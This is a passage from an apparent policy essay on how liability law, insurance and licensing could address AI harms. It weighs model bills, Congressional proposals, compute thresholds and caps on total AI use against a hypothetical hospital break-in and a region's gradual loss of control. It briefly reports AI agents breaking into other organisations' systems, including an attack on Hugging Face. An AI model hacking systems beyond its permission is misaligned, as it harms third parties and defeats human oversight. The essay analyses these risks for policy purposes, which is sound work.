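Privacy is a better precedent for the residents, because courts eventually recognised a new kind of injury. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of posters without her consent. Three years later Georgia's supreme court accepted a similar claim from a man whose photograph an insurance company had used in an advertisement. Neither claim depended on physical injury or property damage. But each company had used one identifiable person's face, whereas nobody in the region case singled out any of the residents. To help them, a court would have to decide how much influence each resident should have had, which constitutions and legislatures normally determine.

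## Proposals to extend liability, and the harms they would still miss

Legislatures can create new grounds for suing without waiting for judges. Campaigners and members of Congress have drafted several bills that would make AI developers pay damages more often. Most would help in cases like the hospital's, where an AI agent breaks into someone's computer system, but they would do much less for the residents of the region that gradually handed its decisions to AI.

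### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute published two model bills for US states in July 2026. One is the product liability bill whose findings describe developers' exclusive access to test results. The other, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own.

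Harm counts as catastrophic if a model causes any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economic stability, public health or safety
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months.

Deaths and injuries count toward the threshold of 100 whether they come from one event or add up over 12 months, but each developer's total is counted separately. If one developer's models caused 90 deaths a year for ten years, 900 people would die without the developer reaching the threshold in any year. If two developers' models each caused 60 deaths in separate accidents in the same year, neither developer would reach it.

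The bill treats training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. American courts usually apply this label only if an activity remains highly dangerous despite reasonable care and few people engage in it. Training frontier models is rare, but whether it remains highly dangerous despite reasonable care is more disputed. The Future of Life Institute argues that it does in its summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. It also argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the evidence is inside a developer's offices. The bill would settle the dispute over danger and remove the need for that proof.

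The bill applies only to a developer that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations and also controls a model capable of catastrophic harm. The computing threshold applies to the developer, not to the individual model as the summary describes. A company that had once passed the threshold could therefore be liable for a smaller model too, while a company that had always stayed below it would not be liable under the bill.

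Several developers may have worked on the same model. Suppose one company releases a model's weights, a second trains the model further, and the modified model causes $3 billion in damage. If both companies are frontier developers, their liability is joint and several, so victims could collect the full $3 billion from the first even if the second has only $200 million.

Under the bill, a developer that releases a model's weights would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model or its descendants cause within five years. If it released the weights in January 2027, it would be liable for such harm until January 2032, even from copies it could no longer change. The bill's wording is unclear on whether the general rule on strict liability would still apply to those copies afterwards.

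Independent deployers, cloud providers, universities and end users are exempt. The exemption covers only this new form of liability, so victims could still sue a deployer for negligence. A developer that used its own model in its own products would not be exempt.

### A product bill that includes deployers

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would not limit liability to catastrophic harm. It would treat frontier models as products under state law, even when developers supply them as online services, and treat their developers as manufacturers. This would settle whether the models are products, a question that has divided courts in the chatbot cases, but a victim would still have to show that the model was defective.

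Unlike the strict liability bill, this proposal would make deployers and distributors jointly and severally liable if their conduct helped cause the harm. The patient whose operation the AI agent disrupted could collect full damages from either the developer or the haulage company. A court would then divide the cost between them based on how much each contributed to the harm and to the defect, and how much each knew about the model. Contracts that made the haulage company cover the developer's share would be void.

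The two approaches to deployers reflect different judgements about who can prevent harm. A haulage company cannot make a model refuse to help build a bioweapon, so the case for exempting it from catastrophe claims is fairly strong. But the company can decide whether the agent needs access to other organisations' systems, and the product bill gives it a reason to decide carefully.

A developer can avoid liability as the manufacturer by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. This defence is narrow because it excludes routine fine-tuning and any modification that the developer knew or should have known its release would make possible. People often strip the safeguards from open-weight models, so a developer would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable. Under the EU's rough one-third test for modified models, someone who alters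 a model with little compute falls outside the rules for providers, whereas this bill would usually leave the original developer liable.

The product bill also covers more companies. Under it, a company is a frontier developer if it has passed the 10²⁶ cut-off or if it develops, maintains or controls a sufficiently capable model. Anysphere, which built its coding model on one from Moonshot AI, might therefore qualify without having done a training run that large.

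### The proposals in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would let people bring product liability claims under federal law and would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Developers could face claims over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises about a product, as well as strict liability claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

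Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without authorisation, but it could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and able to pay. The haulage company would therefore be, in effect, a backup defendant. Foreign developers would have to name someone in the United States to receive legal papers, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains. This would make it easier to sue a company like Alibaba, though not necessarily to collect money from it.

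On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy also announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which addresses the problem that American hacking law requires proof of intent. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that both developers and operators of AI agents could face criminal and civil liability for hacking incidents. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. At a Senate hearing the day before the announcement, Hawley gave the example of an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room, according to Roll Call.

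The Hawley–Murphy bill would not help the hospital if the developer's safeguards were reasonable but failed anyway. Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make developers responsible for the harm their agents cause even if they took reasonable care, as Stanciuc reports. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would make it easier for third parties such as the hospital to sue. Trahan released it for comment as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026 and had not yet introduced it as a bill.

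Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act also began as a discussion draft, in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a draft of nearly 300 pages that would replace state frameworks for regulating AI. The draft would give both developers and deployers a duty of care. Negligence law already requires reasonable care, so how much this duty added would depend on how courts interpreted it.

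All these proposals face political obstacles. The White House prefers to rely on existing law, and at the hearing several of Hawley's fellow Republicans stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

Some legislators want to reduce liability instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supports the bill. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), critical harms include death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage.

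The Illinois thresholds resemble the Future of Life Institute's, but they have the opposite effect. A developer that had been careless but not reckless, and had published the required documents, could be sued for negligence if its model seriously injured 99 people but could be immune if it seriously injured 100. This rule would weaken the incentive to be careful when the most people could be hurt, though a company might reasonably want protection from a claim large enough to bankrupt it.

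### Punitive damages after a near miss

Even strict liability doesn't make a company fully account for a disaster that would cause more damage than the company is worth. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $10 trillion in damage, it can pay only 0.5% of that. If the disaster also destroys the courts or kills the people who would have sued, the developer pays nothing.

Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a smaller AI accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one, a court would add punitive damages, beyond what the victim lost, for the larger risk. The developer would then pay for that risk while it still had the money and the courts still worked.

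Suppose releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion disaster that nobody could collect for. The expected loss is

$10 trillion ÷ 1,000,000 = $10 million.

Suppose the same release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a smaller accident with similar causes. If a court adds $10 billion to the damages for that accident, the expected cost to the developer is

$10 billion ÷ 1,000 = $10 million.

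The developer now faces the full expected cost of the disaster before deciding whether to release the model. A $6 million precaution that would prevent both the accident and the disaster is therefore worth buying. Without punitive damages, the developer would owe only $50 million in ordinary damages if the smaller accident happened, and the precaution would save it only $50,000 on average.

More generally, if the disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and the smaller accident has probability *q*, the extra damages should be *pL*/*q*. The extra damages are therefore smaller when the warning accident is more likely. If that accident had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the court would add only $1 billion each time.

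Nobody knows the probabilities that this otherwise easy calculation requires. The award should be $100 billion if the true risk of disaster is one in 100,000, but $1 billion if it is one in 10 million. After the attack on Hugging Face, a court would have had to decide which larger disaster the break-in resembled and how likely OpenAI's conduct had made that disaster. Experts could disagree about that likelihood by a factor of 100 without any of them being obviously unreasonable.

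American law also limits punitive damages. Courts usually award them only for malicious, reckless or similarly bad conduct, whereas Weil would allow them without it. In 2003 the US Supreme Court suggested that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. In the example, they would be 200 times the ordinary damages. A 1993 case gives Weil's proposal some support. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much more harm, though the defendant had also acted in bad faith.

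Weil returned to liability after the Hugging Face attack. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to make companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute's bills don't provide for punitive damages after near misses.

### Compulsory insurance

A $10 billion award deters a developer only if it might have to pay that much. A start-up with $200 million would face an expected cost of at most $200,000 from the smaller accident, so it would not spend $6 million to prevent it. Compulsory insurance would address this by requiring developers to arrange in advance for someone with more money to cover the damages, as tanker owners and nuclear operators already must.

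An insurer would also have a reason to check the developer's precautions. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in losses, the premium has to be at least $10 million a year. If better containment reduces the chance to 1 in 5,000, that minimum falls to $2 million, so the developer saves $8 million a year before any accident has happened.

AI losses are difficult to insure. Insurers usually estimate risks from past claims, but there are few for advanced AI, and new models can behave differently from the ones behind those claims. Many customers may also suffer losses at once because they use the same model. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims, costing $10 million. If one shared fault causes all the losses, the insurer will pay nothing in most years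 but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of owing $10 billion.

Some insurers want to exclude AI risks, while others sell cover for them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business whose policy includes one may have no cover for injuries or property damage caused by its chatbot. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims. But Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling AI liability cover through Lloyd's of London.

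Anthropic warned its investors that even this growing market might not cover a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute argues that no insurer could cover the losses from the worst failures, yet neither of its model bills requires a developer to hold insurance or set money aside. The strict liability bill would therefore give victims a right to compensation without ensuring that anyone could pay it.

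A workable insurance requirement would probably have to cap each developer's cover and leave the government to pay for anything above the cap. Capped insurance would still help victims of medium-sized accidents. Using insurance to enforce large punitive awards would also require changing the law in states such as California and New York, which do not allow insurers to pay punitive damages for the company that caused the harm.

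### The region case under each proposal

| Proposal | Hospital case | Region case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability model bill | Probably no claim, because the harm is far below the thresholds | No deaths, injuries, property damage or obvious disruption |
| Product liability model bill | The patient could sue the developer and perhaps the haulage company | The models might be defective, but the residents have no recognised injury |
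| AI LEAD Act | The developer is the main target if it can pay | Lost political influence is hard to fit into harm to a business or consumer |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | A claim if safeguards were inadequate | No hacking |
| CLAIM Act draft | A claim even if the developer was careful | The residents would still have to show harm caused by an agent |
| Trump America AI Act draft | A claim if a company broke its duty of care | Every company may have taken reasonable care |
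| Punitive damages for near misses | Higher damages if the break-in revealed a much larger risk | Perhaps no smaller accident for which to award them |
| Compulsory insurance | Money to pay a successful claim | No agreed loss to insure |

Two clauses in the model bills come closer to covering the region than the table suggests. The strict liability bill mentions economic stability. If a fault stopped benefit payments in a region that depends entirely on AI, the region would be in serious trouble, and that could count as a catastrophic disruption. But as long as the models kept working, the region would have faster services, and the clause would not cover its dependence on AI, however little influence its residents had.

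A more promising clause in the product bill would have courts consider whether a person could really understand, direct and overrule a model. An override button would not be enough if employees had no practical way to use it, or no real authority from their organisation to do so. This describes the region well, so a court could find the models defective even though their answers were accurate. That would remove one of the residents' main legal difficulties, but they would still need an injury that state product law recognises. The developer could also reply that it had supplied a usable override and the planning department had decided not to let anyone use it.

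Weil's proposal depends on a smaller accident, and a gradual process may not produce one. A two-week failure during which nobody could pay benefits by hand might count as a near miss, because it would show how dependent the region had become. But for the incentive to work, preventing the smaller accident should also reduce the larger risk. A developer could prevent failures by making its model more reliable, which would give officials less reason to keep staff who could make the payments by hand. Punitive damages for the failure might therefore speed up the loss of control.

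Waiting for the final harm before imposing liability would not work either. Liability deters a company only if the company expects to pay, and people who had lost control of their legislatures and courts might not be able to make it pay. Even if the courts still worked, a company that discounts future costs at 10% a year would treat a $1 billion payment due in 20 years as a cost of about $149 million today, and the managers who made the decision would probably have left before the payment came due.

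The closest wording in Congress is in a proposal about testing, not liability. Roll Call describes a bill by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which could include a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. The list covers part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but testing for a risk doesn't give anyone a right to damages for it.

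### Objections about cost, open models and competition

Stricter liability could discourage useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Suppose a medical model is worth $100 million to patients and hospitals, but its developer earns only $10 million from it. If the model is also expected to cause $15 million in harm, a developer liable for all of it will withdraw the model, even though society would be $85 million better off with it. A government could subsidise the model instead of excusing the developer from liability, but that would require a separate decision and public money. If stricter rules apply only to American companies, competition with China, which worries many Republicans, strengthens this objection.

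A company may stop releasing model weights if it faces five years of possible liability for a catastrophe. The strict liability bill exempts universities, but their researchers often depend on weights that companies release. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote to policymakers opposing a ban on open-weight models, arguing that such models improve defence and transparency. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks open models are more likely to do the opposite.

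The strict liability bill is not a ban, and it would exempt companies that had never passed the 10²⁶ cut-off. It could still lead to fewer large American open models. Companies like Airbnb might then rely even more on Chinese models, and it would be harder to make the developers of those models pay for harm.

Liability may also favour the largest developers. A $10 million insurance premium would hardly matter to a company with Anthropic's market value, but it would take half the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million. The strict liability bill's compute cut-off protects many small companies from this. The product bill protects them less, because a company can be a frontier developer without a large training run. Premiums based on a model's danger rather than its developer's size would be fairer, but a small company with a dangerous model would still have to pay a lot or give up the model.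 Exempting the company would leave its potential victims uninsured.

These objections are strongest against unlimited liability for all harm, and weaker against making a developer pay when its agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems. If careful testing would have prevented the break-in, the hospital should not have to bear the losses so that AI can be cheaper.

### How liability could still slow the process

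A liability rule that isn't about political influence could still affect how quickly people lose it. In the earlier example of two delivery firms, removing human approval saved €10 a job. If liability and insurance added €4 to each unsupervised job, the saving would fall to €6, and the firms would have a weaker reason to remove approval. If they added €12, keeping human approval would be cheaper. Because the cost would apply to both firms, neither would lose business simply by being more careful than its rival.

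It isn't clear that liability would do much to preserve human oversight. If unsupervised AI causes few accidents, liability will add little to the cost of using it, and may even make AI cheaper to insure than human staff. A firm could also keep one employee to approve 500 decisions a day, mainly to have someone to blame. Liability supports human oversight only where the oversight reduces injuries, or where a court examines whether the person was able to intervene.

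Liability can also make companies reveal information. The Future of Life Institute's product bill would require developers to keep six years of records, including test results, incident reports and occasions when someone overrode a model or shut it down. If a developer could not produce these records, a court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case. A patient's lawsuit might show that employees rarely overruled an agent, or had tried to and failed. But a case that settles early may reveal little, and each lawsuit covers only a small part of the economy.

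Liability for smaller harms along the way can still be worthwhile. A wrongly refused benefit or a failed payment system is easier to value than a region's political influence. If companies had to pay for each such harm, agencies might keep enough trained staff to check difficult cases and take over when a model failed. Those staff would also make it easier to reverse course later. This could be one of liability's most useful effects on gradual loss of control, even though no court would have awarded damages for the loss of control itself.

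A legislature could go further by setting a fixed penalty for each important decision that no official had the practical power to overrule, much as California can seek $2,500 for each unfair business practice. At $100 a decision, an agency that processed 200,000 benefit claims this way would owe $20 million. No resident would have to prove an injury or put a price on lost influence. The penalty would fall mainly on the agency, which chooses whether officials can intervene, and on a developer only if its model made intervention impossible. Legislators would still have to decide which decisions officials must be able to overrule, and who checks that they can do so in practice.

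## What licensing developers could and could not do

A licensing authority could stop a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, while damages and penalties come after a company has acted. Gradual loss of control would be much harder to stop through licensing, because the authority could have good reasons to approve each model while people came to depend on all of them together.

### Permission, payment and disclosure

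Suppose a developer wants to release an AI agent that broke into other people's systems in 3 of 1,000 tests.

- Under liability law, it may release the agent, but it has to pay if someone proves that the agent harmed them.
- Under a disclosure rule, it must publish how it manages such risks and report serious incidents, but it may still release the agent.
- Under a licensing rule, it must show a regulator the test results and wait. The regulator can refuse, or agree on condition that the developer fixes the fault.

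*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1984), identifies four factors for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue them, and what each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage over public rules when companies understand a risk better than officials do, because each company can choose the precautions that suit it. Developers know more about their own models, but gradual loss of control depends on how much work employers and public agencies hand over to AI. A government can combine tax records and employment surveys that no developer can see. This favours public rules, though the people with the relevant knowledge would be in tax and labour departments, not in an agency that tests models.

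A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Even the largest developers could not quickly restore lost political influence with money, which is another reason to act early.

The chance that a company will escape a lawsuit favours early rules even more clearly. Shavell argues that a company might escape when the harm is spread thinly over many people, takes a long time to appear, or is hard to trace to its source. The residents of the region that handed its decisions to AI would face all three problems.

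Liability usually costs less to administer than licensing, because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to examine harmless applications as well as dangerous ones. Liability for gradual loss of control would also cost little to administer, but mainly because hardly anyone could sue.

Three of the four factors therefore favour acting before harm occurs. They show that lawsuits are a poor tool for this problem, but they don't establish that licensing developers would work well. Safety rules work best when officials can say what a company must do or avoid, and nobody can yet say at what point selling accurate office software becomes harmful.

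In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell showed that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Officials know too little to set ideal rules, while liability is weaker when companies might not be sued or might be unable to pay in full. Anthropic's Dario Amodei similarly argues for regulation in addition to liability, and says that following the regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

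### Licensing a company, a model or a use

Governments license different things in different industries. A bank needs a licence to operate, a drug company needs approval for each medicine, and a farmer may need a permit for each well. Governments could license AI in any of these ways.

A developer would need a company licence to train or sell advanced models. The licence could set conditions on security, record-keeping and access for inspectors. It could also cover models that are never released to the public, such as the OpenAI prototype involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

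A model licence would cover a single model and be required before its training, internal use or release. This kind of licence suits dangers that tests can reveal, such as an ability to help build biological weapons.

A use licence would go to the deployer. A benefits agency, for example, would need permission to let AI decide claims, whichever model it used. Of these licences, only this one would still work if the agency downloaded an open-weight model from a developer abroad.

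Licensing companies and models would make developers answerable earlier than lawsuits do, but each developer would still be responsible only for its own business. The licensing authority could become responsible for AI's total effect, but only if the law gave it that duty.

### What exists in December 2026

OpenAI openly supported licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have instead passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Under these laws, a developer must publish its plan for managing severe risks, but it does not need the state's approval to train or release a model.

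AEI considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) similarly presents California's law as a way to collect evidence for later policies. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies can check their claims. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it doesn't require companies to get a license, so a state cannot refuse one when it finds a company's plan inadequate.

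Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest of the three laws. It requires large developers to hire independent auditors from 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. SB 315 is separate from the Illinois bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits. Only the state attorneys general can enforce the three laws, so private citizens cannot sue under them.

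None of this is designed for gradual loss of control. CSIS found that American frontier bills set high thresholds for a catastrophe, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. If a parliament's votes came to decide very little, that loss of control would not meet either threshold.

The EU is stricter. Its law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the provider must assess and reduce that risk. The provider does not need approval before release, but the European Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market. The EU's code of practice counts loss of control as a systemic risk, along with harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological or similar weapons, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

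China comes closer to licensing. Since 2023, companies there have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering generative AI to the public. Officials had approved several hundred services by the end of 2025.

The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary measures. CSIS reports that five developers have agreed to let a government centre test their models before release, and that an executive order in June 2026 made early government access to models voluntary. In September, company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In early December, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

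But the government has also used compulsory powers. According to CSIS, the government issued an export control directive on 12 June that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Officials can therefore restrict a particular model without a licensing system, at least on national security grounds.

### Proposals that would require permission

Several American proposals would let the government stop a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. It would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The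 senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

The Great American AI Act, a House draft, raises the same problem with state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

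Amodei's proposal of November 2026 covers more stages of development than the Senate draft. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that government agencies, or organisations they license, should test frontier models. The government could then block the release, training or internal use of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this "something close to a license to train". On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become, but they did not say that a government should enforce them.

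Amodei also wants a waiting period before developers can use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The gap is a good argument for compulsory rules, which would make rivals wait too.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. The paper's proposal mainly addresses dangerous abilities and AI improving itself too fast. It would not limit how many clerks or officials existing models could replace.

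### Why a compute threshold can miss capable models

A licensing law has to define which models or companies need a licence. The American state laws define a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For a basic language model, developers can estimate the number of operations as

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data,

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is below the American threshold but six times the EU's.

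President Biden's administration first used the 10²⁶ threshold in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. According to the Center for Data Innovation, Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first to pass it. The Center also cites a projection that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a rule meant for a handful of models could cover many that are no longer exceptional.

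The threshold can also miss some of the best models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the training that follows a model's initial training. A reply there notes that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

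A developer needs only one model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to count as a frontier developer in California. But duties that apply to individual frontier models do not cover its models below that threshold, even if they are more capable than last year's largest model. A licence for each training run above the threshold would have the same gap, and developers could plan runs to stay just under the limit.

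Lowering the threshold would help for a while. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended 10²⁵ operations since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But if the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, or let a model do more computing when it answers a question, and a training threshold captures neither very well.

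The two main alternatives are to test what models can do and to license companies. Amodei prefers testing to a limit on computing power because developers could continue if they made their models safer. California already applies its strictest rules only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a licensing law could use revenue or research spending without a compute test. A company above the limit would need a licence however efficiently it trained its models. The Anthropic figures strengthen the case for licensing companies, but a start-up with little revenue could still build a dangerous model, as could a company that gives its models away.

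Even with a perfect definition of a frontier developer, licensing would not cover gradual loss of control, because weaker models from smaller companies can also replace people.

### Approving each model does not limit the total

Regulators approve antibiotics one at a time, mainly by asking whether each drug is safe and works for the patients who will take it. A drug can easily pass this review and still add to resistance. Almost every antibiotic that doctors prescribe is licensed, but using them still leads to resistance.

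The same thing can happen with wells. Suppose 100 farms each apply to pump 1 unit of water a year from an aquifer that rain refills with 60 units a year. One well takes less than 2% of the refill, so an official who considers each application separately can reasonably approve all of them. The farms then pump 100 units a year, and the aquifer loses 40. If it holds 800 usable units, they will run out in 20 years, even though every farm obeys its permit.

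| Rule | Wells | Units per well | Total pumped | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each permit judged alone | 100 | 1 | 100 | 40 |
| Stricter permits | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 20 |
| Stricter permits, but more wells | 125 | 0.8 | 100 | 40 |
| Total capped at 60 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 0 |
| Total capped at 60, with more wells | 125 | 0.48 | 60 | 0 |

Stricter permits help only until enough new farms arrive. To protect the aquifer, the official must track total pumping and be able to refuse the sixty-first farm a full unit because of what the first sixty already pump. That farm would be doing nothing worse than its neighbours, so the official needs a law that allows refusal based on the total.

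An AI regulator that approves models one by one has the same problem. It can check whether a model helps with cyberattacks or deceives its users. If ten models pass, the regulator has no reason to reject any of them, and their developers can sell them to any number of employers. Official approval might increase AI use by reassuring cautious customers.

A government can approve AI services individually while trying to increase total AI use, as China does. Its approvals are meant to control what each service does, not how much people depend on AI. In August 2025, China's State Council set a target for more than 70% of the relevant market to adopt AI devices and agents by 2027.

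The best argument for model licensing is that it could limit the total indirectly. If the government blocked models that could do most jobs, companies could not use them to replace most workers. Slower progress would also give schools, tax systems and courts more time to adapt. But, like a court order against new models, licensing would leave existing ones in use, and firms can take years to adopt technology that is already available.

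### What a cap on the sum would mean

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the closest current proposal to a cap. It proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that may be used to make AI more capable, with independent auditors checking how each company used its computers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid AI progress, by about a year.

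The proposed limit on research would not limit the use of AI, and it could worsen gradual loss of control by freeing computing power to serve customers. In an illustration with a less strict limit, Larsen and Dean show research on new capabilities falling from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. If the company's total computing power stayed the same, it would have about 2.7 times as much for customers. It might then cut prices, which might lead more firms to automate. The proposal could still be worthwhile for reducing the risk of a sudden takeover.

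A cap on use would need a unit of measurement. The computing power that runs models for customers is fairly easy to measure in large data centres, but developers keep finding ways to do more with it. If the computing power needed for a task halved every year, a fixed cap would allow eight times as much work after three years.

Deciding which work counts is also difficult. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) address this problem for limits on research. They want a definition that companies cannot avoid by relabelling their work, and would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Applied to ordinary use, that approach could lead a government to ration harmless uses, such as writing birthday greetings, along with consequential ones, such as mortgage decisions.

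It would make more sense to count important decisions that no person has really considered. A government could limit the share of benefit claims or loan applications that AI decides alone, although inspectors would have to check whether officials were thinking about the cases or just clicking "approve".

The government would then have to choose the limit. Water experts can estimate how fast rain refills an aquifer, but nobody knows how many decisions a society can hand to AI and still be able to take them back. A minimum level of human capacity may be easier to set. Suppose an agency receives 200,000 claims a year and a trained official can decide 2,000. The agency would need 100 officials to decide them all without AI. A law could require it to keep at least 30, who could handle the 60,000 most urgent claims if the AI failed or the government decided to stop using it.

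No existing body has a mandate to manage the total, and an agency that tests models for dangerous abilities would have no authority over employment or tax. A legislature that created such a body would have to accept slower growth or higher costs to reduce a danger that voters might not notice, and firms in countries without a cap could undercut domestic firms.

Licensing developers could at least supply some of the information such a body would need. A licence could require a developer to report how much each industry used its hosted AI, much as meters record the water pumped from wells. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives figures on how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee the company's agents and how it divides its computing power, but these cover only work inside Anthropic. Figures for banks, courts and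 government departments would be more useful for tracking gradual loss of control, though developers could not report the use of models that people had downloaded.

### Licensing high-stakes uses

Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers should not have to manage these risks alone. Some American rules already apply to how organisations use AI. The Center for Data Innovation cites laws in Colorado and Illinois and regulations in California, which deal with problems such as discrimination and misuse of data. These rules do not generally require a licence for each use, but legislators could build on them.

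In the region that gradually handed its decisions to AI, the planning department might need a licence to let a model decide applications. The regulator could require the department to keep trained staff, give them authority to overrule the model, and work without the model for one week a year. If the department could not do its work that week, the regulator could suspend the licence until the department had hired and trained more people. As with fixed penalties, no resident would have to prove an injury.

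The EU has used a similar approach for antibiotics. Since 2006 it has banned farmers from giving them to animals to speed up growth, but vets can still prescribe them for sick animals. The ban reduced a use with little medical benefit and left useful drugs on the market, though it did not end resistance.

Licensing the use of AI would require many officials if it covered too many uses. If 500,000 organisations needed a licence and each application took an official 20 hours, the applications would take 10 million hours, or a year's work for about 5,000 officials. A government could reduce the work by licensing only uses where mistakes or dependence on AI would be especially serious, such as benefits, courts, policing and large-scale lending.

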